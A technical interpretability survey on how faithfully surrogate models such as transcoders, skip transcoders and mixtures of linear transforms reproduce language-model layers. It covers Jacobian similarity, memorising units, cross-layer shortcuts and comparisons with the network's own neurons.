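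Letting the gate vary only partly solves the problem. Differentiating through the gate as well and multiplying the derivatives by the activations gives "France" 1.6 and "capital" 2.4. The edge from "capital" is now visible, but the two numbers add up to 4, while the transform contributes only 1.

A separate explanation for the gate avoids this double counting. Apart from the SAE's error, the value inside the gate is

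$$e_t\cdot x-b_t\approx(e_t\cdot b-b_t)+\sum_i f_i(x)\,(e_t\cdot d_i),$$

so each feature makes its own additive contribution. In the example, "France" contributes 0.3 and "capital" 1.2, against a threshold of 1. Kamath and colleagues explain attention in a similar way, but an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two token positions, and the positions also compete for attention. A gate needs only a single list of features. A complete graph would thus need one set of edges for what passes through each transform and another for what opened it.

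### Reading the matrix itself

Listing the features that pass through a transform may not explain its matrix, especially at rank 512. The skip transcoder has the same problem with its one large matrix. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), which introduced the skip transcoder, left interpreting that matrix to future work and suggested singular value decomposition as a possible tool.

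Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of directions, one to read and one to write, each pair with a singular value that gives its strength. A transform of rank 512 has 512 pairs, but a few may be enough to describe it if their singular values are much larger than the rest. However, the read directions are always perpendicular to each other, while the feature directions in an SAE usually aren't. The method also works badly for rotations. When a matrix turns several planes by different angles without stretching them, all the singular values are equal, so the choice of directions is arbitrary and a pair can mix several planes.

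Eigenvalues handle that case better, because rotating a plane by an angle $\theta$ gives the eigenvalues $\cos\theta\pm i\sin\theta$. They also take little compute, since the nonzero eigenvalues of the large matrix $U_tV_t$ are those of the $r_t\times r_t$ matrix $V_tU_t$. Kamath and colleagues computed eigenvalues for the two sets of heads in the banana example. The matrices that determine attention had mostly positive eigenvalues in the heads that check for a match and mostly negative ones in the heads that check for a mismatch, which fits their roles. But eigenvalues are informative only if a transform writes to the same subspace that it reads. If it reads countries in one subspace and writes capitals in a perpendicular one, all its eigenvalues are zero, no matter how it maps countries to capitals.

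### Autoencoder errors as pairs of a feature and a transform

Transforms have no features of their own and must be described using SAE features, so any account of them leaves out what the SAEs miss. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the part of an activation that the dictionary misses becomes an error node, which has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. Kamath and colleagues showed that Haiku attends to a "correct answer" feature when answering a multiple-choice question, but error nodes hid much of how the model had worked out which answer was correct. The five-organisation review reports that errors often block the tracing of important circuits.

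Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these errors include rare concepts that a feature paired with a transform could represent, but they had not tested this. Suppose that an SAE has a feature for Bhutan but none for its capital, Thimphu, because Thimphu is too rare in the training text. The capital transform, applied to the Bhutan feature, could still produce the vector for Thimphu, which the next SAE would fail to reconstruct. We could then label the error as "Bhutan" passed through "capital".

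The algebra is simple if one holds fixed which features of the later SAE are active. If $x'$ is the vector after the layer, the error is $(I-P)\,x'$ plus a constant, where $P=\sum_j d_je_j^\top$ sums over those active features. The share of each pair of a source feature and a transform is then

$$(I-P)\,g_t(x)\,f_s(x)\,U_tV_t\,d_s.$$

Other shares come from the residual stream, the attention layer, the earlier SAE's error and the MOLT's own error. The proposal would be useful if a few pairs accounted for most of the error and had sensible names.

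Following a concept that has no SAE feature through several layers also requires following chains of transforms. With ten active transforms in each layer, a source feature has 100 possible chains through two layers and 1,000 through three. Kamath and colleagues put an SAE at every layer to avoid the same growth in the number of paths through attention heads, so explaining errors this way would bring that problem back.

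## How fidelity to the original layer is measured

A label like "the capital transform" describes the surrogate, and it applies to the original layer only if the two compute their outputs in the same way. Nobody can check this directly in a trained language model, so researchers rely on four indirect measures: reconstruction error, replacement loss, agreement under perturbation and Jacobian similarity. The last two can detect differences in mechanism that the first two miss, but a surrogate can score well on all four and still work differently from the original layer.

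### Reconstruction error

Let $f$ be the original layer, $g$ the surrogate and $\bar f$ the layer's average output. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|g(x)-f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|f(x)-\bar f\|^2},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over a sample of inputs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the explained variance, which is 1 − FVU, together with a second ratio:

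$$\text{L2 norm error ratio}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|g(x)-f(x)\|}{\mathbb E\,\|f(x)\|}.$$

Its surrogates for MLP and attention layers all had an explained variance above 0.6 and an error ratio below 0.3. A surrogate can have a low error ratio and still explain little of the variance, because only explained variance subtracts the average output. Suppose a layer's output is a constant vector of length 10 plus a part of length 1 that varies with the input. A surrogate that always returns the constant has an error ratio of about 0.1 but an explained variance of 0.

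FVU has a similar weakness, since it weights all output directions equally, including those that later layers hardly use. Shabalin and Piotrowski added further corrections to their pruned neurons, which lowered FVU but left the model's predictions no closer to the original's. A low error is also weak evidence of accuracy on inputs unlike those in the sample. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a surrogate with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function, with large errors on other inputs.

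### Replacement loss

For replacement loss, let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token, $q$ the probabilities once the surrogate is in place, and $y$ the token that actually comes next. The two common versions are the rise in cross-entropy and the KL divergence:

$$\Delta\text{CE}=\mathbb E\big[\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big],\qquad \text{KL}=\mathbb E\sum_{k}p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}.$$

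The rise in cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities the two models give the actual next token. If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the modified model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token comes next, the cross-entropy does not rise, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. When cross-entropy is averaged over positions, gains at some can also cancel losses at others. This cannot happen with KL divergence because it is never negative.

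The result depends heavily on how many layers the researcher replaces, because errors that look modest in each layer can add up. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, but when it replaced all the MLP layers, it changed the most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. The prompts were hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

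Training on the measure itself can also improve the score. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear correction for their neurons partly on the KL divergence, which gave the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained on reconstruction alone. Without the correction, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B.

Neither reconstruction error nor replacement loss can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs on the test data. In the invented addition example, the lookup table and the ten rotations were both exact on all 100 pairs of digits, so a researcher has to change the input to tell them apart.

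### Agreement under perturbation

If a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the input, the outputs of the two layers change by

$$\Delta_f=f(x+\delta)-f(x),\qquad \Delta_g=g(x+\delta)-g(x).$$

One can then compare the directions of these changes with their cosine similarity, and their sizes as well with the normalised squared error $\|\Delta_g-\Delta_f\|^2/\|\Delta_f\|^2$.

Ameisen and colleagues applied this test to whole models. They added the surrogate's error on each prompt back in as a constant and froze the attention patterns in both models, so the two agreed exactly before the perturbation. They then changed the vector at one token in one of three ways: by moving it along a unit's encoder vector, by moving it in a random direction, or by changing the activation of an earlier unit. They consider the last the most realistic, because random changes may fall mostly in directions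 the model hardly uses, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the surrogate is most sensitive.

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. If $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the error is $2-2c$, which is 0.4 for $c=0.8$, so the surrogate's response was roughly the right size but about 37 degrees off. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially the error in size, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation layers explains much of the error in size, in which case that error is little evidence about the transcoders.

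In another test, the researchers removed units one at a time and compared the effects on later units with those their attribution graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. Only a unit's indirect effects really test the graph, because the method of intervention nearly guarantees that its direct effects will match.

### Jacobian similarity

Comparing the two layers' Jacobians covers every very small perturbation at once. Lindsey and colleagues flatten each Jacobian into one long vector and average the cosine similarity over inputs:

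$$\text{similarity}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\langle J_f(x),J_g(x)\rangle}{\|J_f(x)\|_F\,\|J_g(x)\|_F}\right],\qquad \langle A,B\rangle=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}=\text{tr}(A^\top B).$$

The cosine ignores scale, so a surrogate that responds half as strongly as the original to every change still scores 1. A few large entries can also dominate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that fewer than ten neurons or transcoder units largely determined the score at many layers of the Gemma 3 models. All of them were aligned with the weights of a normalisation layer, and the researchers had to divide out those weights before the measure was useful.

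### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which a surrogate copies its target accurately by a different mechanism. He describes the work as informal and preliminary. The original layer computes absolute values, which takes two ReLU neurons for each coordinate:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)=|x_i|.$$

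Each input coordinate was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a tanh penalty learned almost exactly the original neurons. One trained with an ordinary L1 penalty learned duplicates and gave messier results.

Olah then made 5 percent of the inputs identical copies of one point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional unit that contributes

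$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. This unit recognises $p$ and writes $p$. Meanwhile, the units for the first three coordinates rotated slightly so that they no longer fired on $p$. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original had not.

Memorising units form only when there is both repeated data and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the two, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. The penalty favours memorising units because one can replace three ordinary units. With an L1 penalty scaled by decoder length, the memorising unit's penalty at $p$ is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, compared with 3 for the three ordinary units.

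Olah's score for memorisation compares what unit $i$ writes at $p$, which we can call $w_i$, with the direction of $p$ and with the individual coordinates:

$$m_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(w_i\cdot\frac{p}{\|p\|}-\max_{j\le3}\,w_i\cdot e_j\Big),$$

where $e_j$ is the unit vector along coordinate $j$. The memorising unit writes $p$ and scores $\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$. An ordinary unit writes $e_1$ and scores zero. Researchers can't use this score on a language model, because they would have to know the memorised points in advance.

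### What the Jacobian shows at the memorised point

The Jacobian reveals the difference without this knowledge. We can leave out the coordinates that are zero and write $p=(1,1,1)$. Near $p$ the original layer returns its input unchanged, so its Jacobian is the identity $I$. If $3\lambda-b=1$, the memorising unit alone gives exactly the right output at $p$, but its Jacobian is $\lambda pp^\top$, a matrix with $\lambda$ in every entry. The cosine similarity between the two is

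$$\frac{\text{tr}(\lambda pp^\top)}{\|\lambda pp^\top\|_F\,\|I\|_F}=\frac{3\lambda}{3\lambda\sqrt3}=\frac1{\sqrt3}\approx0.58.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9 changes the unit's output from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$, while the original's output changes to $(0.9,1,1)$. Every output of the surrogate depends on all three inputs, but each output of the original depends only on the input with the same index.

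However, a score of 0.58 doesn't prove that a unit memorises, because it is the highest score that any rank-one matrix can reach against this Jacobian, by the formula for the rank limit on transcoders. The faithful unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ on its own also scores 0.58, although it gets two of the three outputs wrong. A low similarity can therefore mean that the surrogate has the wrong units or too few, and one needs the reconstruction error to tell which.

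### Matching Jacobians during training

Olah's remedy was to add a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_f(x)-J_g(x)\|_F^2.$$

Computing this directly is expensive in a large model. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. Write $A$ for $J_f-J_g$, and suppose that $\mathbb E[vv^\top]=I/K$ for some constant $K$. Because $v^\top Bv=\text{tr}(Bvv^\top)$ for any matrix $B$,

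$$K\,\mathbb E\|Av\|^2=K\,\mathbb E\big[v^\top A^\top Av\big]=K\,\text{tr}\big(A^\top A\;\mathbb E[vv^\top]\big)=\text{tr}(A^\top A)=\|A\|_F^2.$$

The average over random vectors therefore equals the penalty exactly. $K$ is $1$ if the coordinates of $v$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, and $d$ if $v$ is a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions. Each sample requires only the derivative along one direction, which takes little compute.

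In the example with $\lambda=1$, the memorising unit has a penalty of 6 at $p$, while the three ordinary units have none. When Olah trained the transcoder with the penalty, the memorising unit disappeared. The repair was not perfect, because the units for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

The penalty weights all directions equally, including those along which real inputs never vary. If $v$ were instead drawn from a distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the same derivation would give $\text{tr}(A\Sigma A^\top)$, which puts more weight on the directions in which $v$ varies most. Sampling $v$ from the differences between real inputs would focus the penalty on realistic changes.

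### How a surrogate can fake its Jacobian

A surrogate can also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. Research on adversarial attacks calls this gradient masking. A unit with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope while it is barely active. For example, take a unit with the activation

$$\text{ReLU}(100x_1-99.99)$$

and the decoder vector $0.01\,e_1$. At $x_1=1$ its activation is 0.01, and it adds only 0.0001 to the output. Its L1 penalty is also 0.0001. But it adds $100\times0.01=1$ to the first entry of the Jacobian, as much as a genuine unit would. If $x_1$ falls below 0.9999 the unit switches off, so it has almost no effect on how the surrogate responds to real changes.

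Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps a good deal, because it penalises weakly active units relatively more than L1 does. But it does not close the loophole completely. With a factor of 4 inside the tanh, the penalty on the unit above would still be only 0.0004. He also suggests penalising each active unit's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors. For this unit, that product is 1. He had not tested this second penalty.

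### Why a perfect match is undesirable

An approximation can match the original layer's Jacobian too closely if the layer is in superposition. Olah gives the example of a feature spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When only this feature is present, he expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. The small ones are side effects of superposition, so an explanation should leave them out.

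Suppose that the large singular value is 1 and the nine small ones are 0.2 each. A surrogate that captures only the real feature then has a Jacobian similarity of

$$\frac1{\sqrt{1+9\times0.2^2}}\approx0.86,$$

while one that also copies the side effects scores 1. The second surrogate looks more faithful but is a worse explanation. Olah concludes that researchers should push for a closer match without expecting a perfect one. He doesn't say where to stop, and the answer would depend on how much of a real layer's Jacobian comes from superposition, which nobody has measured.

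### MOLT's Jacobian results

Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of MOLTs and transcoders on Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model. They had not yet done this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on which MOLTs had shown much lower reconstruction error. At equal L0, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders with the same number of parameters. The transcoders' similarity also seemed to fall as they grew, while the MOLTs' was more stable.

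Lindsey and colleagues show these results as curves and give no values in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. For comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

The rank limit on transcoders can explain the gap, but not why larger transcoders did worse, because the limit depends on the number of active units, not the size of the dictionary. The decline is probably real, since Ameisen and colleagues also saw a slight decline in the same model with larger perturbations. Larger transcoders may do worse because a larger dictionary has more room for narrow units that each fit a small group of similar inputs, much as Olah's extra unit fits $p$. No one appears to have tested this.

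Superposition makes the comparison harder to interpret. A MOLT's active transforms can have a combined rank in the hundreds, so it could score higher by matching small singular values that a good explanation would leave out, which a transcoder with few active units can't do. Comparing each surrogate with only the largest singular directions of the original Jacobian would test this. If the MOLT's advantage remained, that would be better evidence that transforms capture the layer's main operations.

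### A memorising transform that passes the test

A high Jacobian similarity doesn't rule out memorisation in a MOLT either. The following example is invented and comes from none of the papers. The original is again Olah's absolute-value layer, with three coordinates. Ordinary inputs have at most one nonzero coordinate, and the point $p=(1,1,1)$ occurs repeatedly. Let $\text{step}(z)$ be 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and give the surrogate the transform

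$$\text{step}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2.5)\;I\,x.$$

One transform has a gate that opens only near $p$. Other transforms handle ordinary inputs and are off at $p$. For the first coordinate, a transform with the gate $\text{step}(x_1-x_2-x_3)$ returns $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive, and one with the gate $\text{step}(-x_1)$ returns $-x_1$ when $x_1$ is negative. The other two coordinates have transforms of the same kind.

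This surrogate has zero reconstruction error on all its data. Its Jacobian at $p$ also matches the original layer's exactly, because the step gate is flat where it is open and the matrix is the identity. But the original layer has no unit for $p$. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.4, the surrogate's gate closes, all its other transforms stay off, and its output drops to zero.

The table compares this transform with three other ways to handle $p$, including the same transform with the gate $\text{ReLU}(2(x_1+x_2+x_3)-5)$. All four give the correct output at $p$.

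| What is active at $p$ | Jacobian similarity at $p$ | Output at $(0.9,1,1)$ | Output at $(0.4,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary ReLU units (same as the original) | 1 | $(0.9,\,1,\,1)$ | $(0.4,\,1,\,1)$ |
| One memorising transcoder unit, $\lambda=1$ | 0.58 | $(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.9)$ | $(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.4)$ |
| One memorising transform, ReLU gate | 0.73 | $(0.72,\,0.8,\,0.8)$ | $(0,\,0,\,0)$ |
| One memorising transform, step gate | 1 | $(0.9,\,1,\,1)$ | $(0,\,0,\,0)$ |

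The ReLU gate gives the transform away because its value rises as the input approaches $p$. Let $g$ be the gate's value at $p$, let $\lambda p$ be its gate vector with $\lambda>0$, and let $M$ be the transform's matrix. A correct output requires $gMp=p$. By the product rule, the Jacobian then maps $p$ to

$$gMp+\lambda(p\cdot p)\,Mp=\Big(1+\frac{3\lambda}{g}\Big)p,$$

while the true Jacobian maps $p$ to itself. A ReLU gate of this kind therefore can't match both the output and the Jacobian, however one chooses the matrix. The loophole needs a gate that jumps to its full value and then stays flat, or nearly so.

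Perturbations shorter than $0.5/\sqrt3\approx0.29$ can't reveal the step gate, because they leave it open and the surrogate then agrees exactly with the original. Random perturbations would also be a poor way to find the gate's edge in a real model, so a researcher would have to look for it deliberately. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a random change has to be about 8 units long, more than four times the length of $p$, before its typical component along any one direction reaches 0.29.

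### Searching for the worst case

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with formal verification, which proves bounds that hold for every input in a region. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP layer on a region $\mathcal H$ if

$$\max_i\,\big|f_i(x)-g_i(x)\big|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal H.$$

A region is built by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, running the variants through the model, and enclosing the vectors that reach the layer. An automatic attack then searches the region for the largest difference it can find between the outputs of the original layer and its approximation. This difference is a lower bound on the smallest valid $\delta$, and a verifier proves an upper bound.

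In GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer, both for transcoders and for SAEs, whose outputs were compared with the vectors they reconstruct. The gap grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders. The lower bound also rose, so weakness in the verifier does not fully explain the growth. Some of the growth could reflect larger activations in later layers, because $\delta$ is an absolute difference. Penalising the verified difference during training reduced the upper bound by about 90 percent for an SAE at layer 6.

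Ladner and Althoff also measured whether the same units stay active when a sentence is reworded. They took the 20 most active units for each version and divided the number of shared units by the number that appeared in either list. When they replaced one word with a synonym, this overlap averaged 0.79 across layers for GPT-2's transcoders and 0.57 for Gemma 2 2B's. This tests robustness more than fidelity. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token on 21 percent of these paraphrases, so a faithful surrogate should change as well. A surrogate could also have perfect overlap without explaining anything about the layer, if the same units were active on every input.

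A worst-case search over a large enough region would expose the step gate above. But because it compares only outputs, it could not distinguish two layers that compute the same outputs over that region in different ways.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

In a network whose mechanism researchers already know, they can check a surrogate's mechanism directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) does this with a hand-built network for the logical function

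$$(a\text{ XOR }b)\text{ AND }(c\text{ XOR }d),$$

where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The four inputs are each +1 or −1. The first MLP layer has four neurons, such as $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, which detect the two XORs. The second has a single neuron that adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only if both XORs are true.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 units per layer reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it used no units in the second layer. Eight units in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A researcher studying this surrogate would conclude that the network solves the task in one step instead of two. Ordinary per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

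The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a unit's decoder vectors. A unit that writes equally strongly to $N$ layers therefore incurs $\sqrt N$ times the penalty of a unit that writes to one layer, whereas $N$ separate units would incur $N$ times the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues warned of a similar problem when they introduced cross-layer transcoders. On a prompt about capitals, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. The merged graph was easier to read, but it hid a possible interaction in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other.

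No test of outputs on the 16 inputs could detect the missing step, but a perturbation between the two layers would. Removing the signal that $a$ and $b$ differ stops the original's second layer from outputting "true", but leaves the surrogate's answer unchanged because its units have already taken $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as input. Comparing Jacobians at the second layer would also reveal it, since the surrogate's output there doesn't depend on that layer's input.

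The evidence from language models is weaker because nobody knows the true circuits, so when two methods disagree, either could be right. For example, when Gemma 2 2B continued the text of a software licence, per-layer transcoders suggested that it used both general grammatical features and memorised text, while cross-layer transcoders suggested that it used memorisation alone.

A MOLT that replaces one layer can't take this particular shortcut because it reads and writes only at that layer. Olah notes that a per-layer surrogate has to predict the correct vector after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original. His one-layer toy model shows that some divergence is still possible.

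### A language model with known units

The most realistic check against a known answer uses the small language model from *Sparse Transformer*, whose MLP outputs are sums of known vectors. The model has five layers, and in each MLP layer only the eight most active of the 8,192 ReLU neurons fire on each token. The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 units each on the middle layer. A transcoder with eight active units could in principle copy that layer exactly.

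To see how close the surrogates came, the researchers found the most similar learned vector for each true one and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(u_i,r_j),$$

where $u_i$ are the true vectors and $r_j$ the learned ones. The comparison covers the directions that neurons write to and, for transcoders, also those that they read from. The figures are averages over three training runs.

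| Surrogate | Normalised squared error | Match of read directions | Match of write directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 16 active | 0.0068 | 0.593 | 0.720 |
| Transcoder, 8 active | 0.0094 | 0.564 | 0.709 |
| Transcoder, 4 active | 0.0237 | 0.493 | 0.661 |
| Matryoshka transcoder, 8 active | 0.0361 | 0.422 | 0.559 |
| SAE, 16 active | 0.0247 | – | 0.469 |
| SAE, 8 active | 0.0358 | – | 0.464 |
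| SAE, 4 active | 0.0681 | – | 0.378 |

Even with an error below 1 percent, the transcoder with eight active units had read directions that matched the true ones at only 0.564. This is well above the average of about 0.24 expected for the best match among 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions, but far from an exact match, which was possible. The measure counts every neuron equally, including rare ones and the 3.5 percent that almost never fire, so the match may be better for the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output.

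Among the transcoders, those with lower error always had write directions that matched the true ones more closely, but error was a poor predictor of this match across different kinds of surrogate. The Matryoshka transcoder and the SAE with eight active units had almost the same error, but their match scores were 0.559 and 0.464. The SAE with 16 active units had a lower error than the Matryoshka transcoder and still matched less well. This is a reason for caution about MOLT's lower reconstruction error on Haiku, which also comes from comparing two kinds of surrogate.

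As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a MOLT, or any other surrogate built from low-rank matrices, against a known mechanism. *Sparse Transformer* covers only SAEs and transcoders, and its layers would put a MOLT at a disadvantage because each neuron in them reads one direction and writes one direction. A fair test would also need a network whose layers consist of known gated matrices of higher rank. Researchers could then match each true matrix to the most similar learned one, by the cosine similarity used for Jacobians, and check whether the learned gates open on the same inputs.

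## Whether the network's own neurons serve as well

Researchers train transcoders, MxDs and MOLTs because they doubt that an MLP layer's own neurons are good units of explanation. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published the most detailed challenge to that view. They found that a layer's few strongest neurons can preserve a model's predictions better than a transcoder does, and that many of a transcoder's most active units are near-copies of neurons. So a learned surrogate should have to outperform the neurons too, but nobody appears to have tested a MOLT against them.

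### Earlier results for and against neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with a baseline of neurons in 2025. They set every neuron whose activation was below a chosen threshold to zero, and found that transcoders did much better on reconstruction error and on two automatic measures of interpretability. But they did not train anything to make up for the zeroed neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got a better result for neurons. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for one behaviour. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The athlete that the managers". Let $m$ be the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. To score a circuit $C$, the researchers fixed all other units at their average activations and computed

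$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every unit is fixed. About 200 neurons scored close to 1, as good as circuits of SAE units of similar size.

Neurons did better because of two changes. The first was to use the layer's hidden neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the layer's output vector as its neurons. The second was a better way to estimate each neuron's importance, called RelP. It holds the nonlinear factors at their values for the input, multiplies each activation by a gradient, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Halving prevents the double counting seen with the neuron that computes $x_1x_2$, where the Jacobian gave twice the true output.

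Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. However, they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their main comparison used SAEs, not transcoders.

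*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) scored neurons on a standard SAE benchmark. The table shows some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For the last row, one of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where each came from.

| Measure | Ten strongest neurons per token | Transcoder | Neurons of an untrained model |
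|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of probes on a few units | 0.768 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Units with a clear pattern | 18 of 50 | 27 of 50 | – |

The untrained model in the third column weakens the case for neurons, because it also has almost no absorption and its neurons do better in probes than the ten strongest neurons of the trained model. Similar scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that two sets of units are equally meaningful. The human ratings favour the transcoder, although most of its extra readable units responded to surface patterns such as a particular word.

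### From a gated neuron to a sparse unit

A gated neuron reads two directions, whereas a transcoder unit reads one. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that the difference nearly disappears when the neuron is strongly active. Write $w_g$ and $w_u$ for its two input vectors and $w_d$ for its output vector. Its activation is

$$a=\phi(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_g\cdot x,\quad u=w_u\cdot x.$$

For SwiGLU and similar layers, $\phi(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative. Strong activations therefore mostly have a positive $g$, and they take the sign of $u$. In that range $a\approx gu$, and the gradient is

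$$\nabla a\approx u\,w_g+g\,w_u.$$

If $g$ and $|u|$ are about equal, this points along $w_g+w_u$ when $u$ is positive. When $u$ is negative, the activation becomes more strongly negative along $w_g-w_u$. One neuron thus gives two units:

| Unit | Direction it reads | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive activations | $w_g+w_u$ | $w_d$ |
| Negative activations | $w_g-w_u$ | $-w_d$ |

For example, let $w_g=(1,0)$ and $w_u=(0,1)$ in a SwiGLU layer. The activation is 8.6 at $x=(3,3)$, −8.6 at $(3,-3)$ and −0.4 at $(-3,3)$. The direction $w_g+w_u$ approximates the gradient less well when $w_g\cdot x$ and $w_u\cdot x$ differ in magnitude. At $(1,9)$ the activation is 6.6, and the gradient lies mostly along $w_g$, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 to $w_g+w_u$. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction roughly matched the prediction.

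Shabalin and Piotrowski prune the layer by keeping the 32 to 128 neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token. A fixed threshold would work badly in some models, such as Qwen 3, where the threshold that keeps a given number of neurons rises about tenfold from early to late layers.

The pruned layer has the form of a narrow transcoder, with 20,480 units for the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B.

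### Better predictions with a higher error

Pruning alone badly damages Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained corrections to the pruned output $y$, starting with a single linear map:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{recon}}\,y+b.$$

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders at a similar L0, but a substantially higher FVU. The lower KL divergence held across the models tested.

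A second version adds $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, a fixed linear map of the layer's input like the one in a skip transcoder. A third version also adds a learned rank-one term for each neuron that the neuron's activation switches on, with separate vectors for positive and negative activations. These additions lowered FVU but not KL divergence. In the main text, Shabalin and Piotrowski write that they close part of the gap in FVU. But in the appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski place the transcoders between the first version and the second, which would mean that neurons with a skip matrix beat transcoders on both measures.

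The third version is the most relevant to MOLT because each neuron gates a small linear map. Its result suggests that some of MOLT's advantage in reconstruction error on Claude 3.5 Haiku could also come from parts of the output that later layers hardly use.

This evidence raises doubt but is not conclusive. The skip matrix probably accounts for most of the reduction in FVU, since adding the rank-one terms did not always lower it much further. All three versions were also trained partly on KL divergence, so the first version may already have come close to the lowest KL divergence that pruned neurons can reach. A MOLT also learns its own gates and uses matrices of rank 32 or more instead of rank-one terms.

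FVU and KL divergence can also rank transcoders differently when the transcoders are used alone. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report an FVU of 0.156 and a KL divergence of 4.59 for a transcoder from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. A transcoder they trained themselves had a slightly higher FVU, 0.166, but a KL divergence of only 0.77. The FVU figures are not strictly comparable, because the two transcoders predict the layer's output at different points. A fairer test of neurons would compare them with transcoders that have the same correction, trained on the same objective.

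### Graphs built from neurons

One way to judge an attribution graph whose nodes are neurons is its replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. With 10 to 100 units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained did not.

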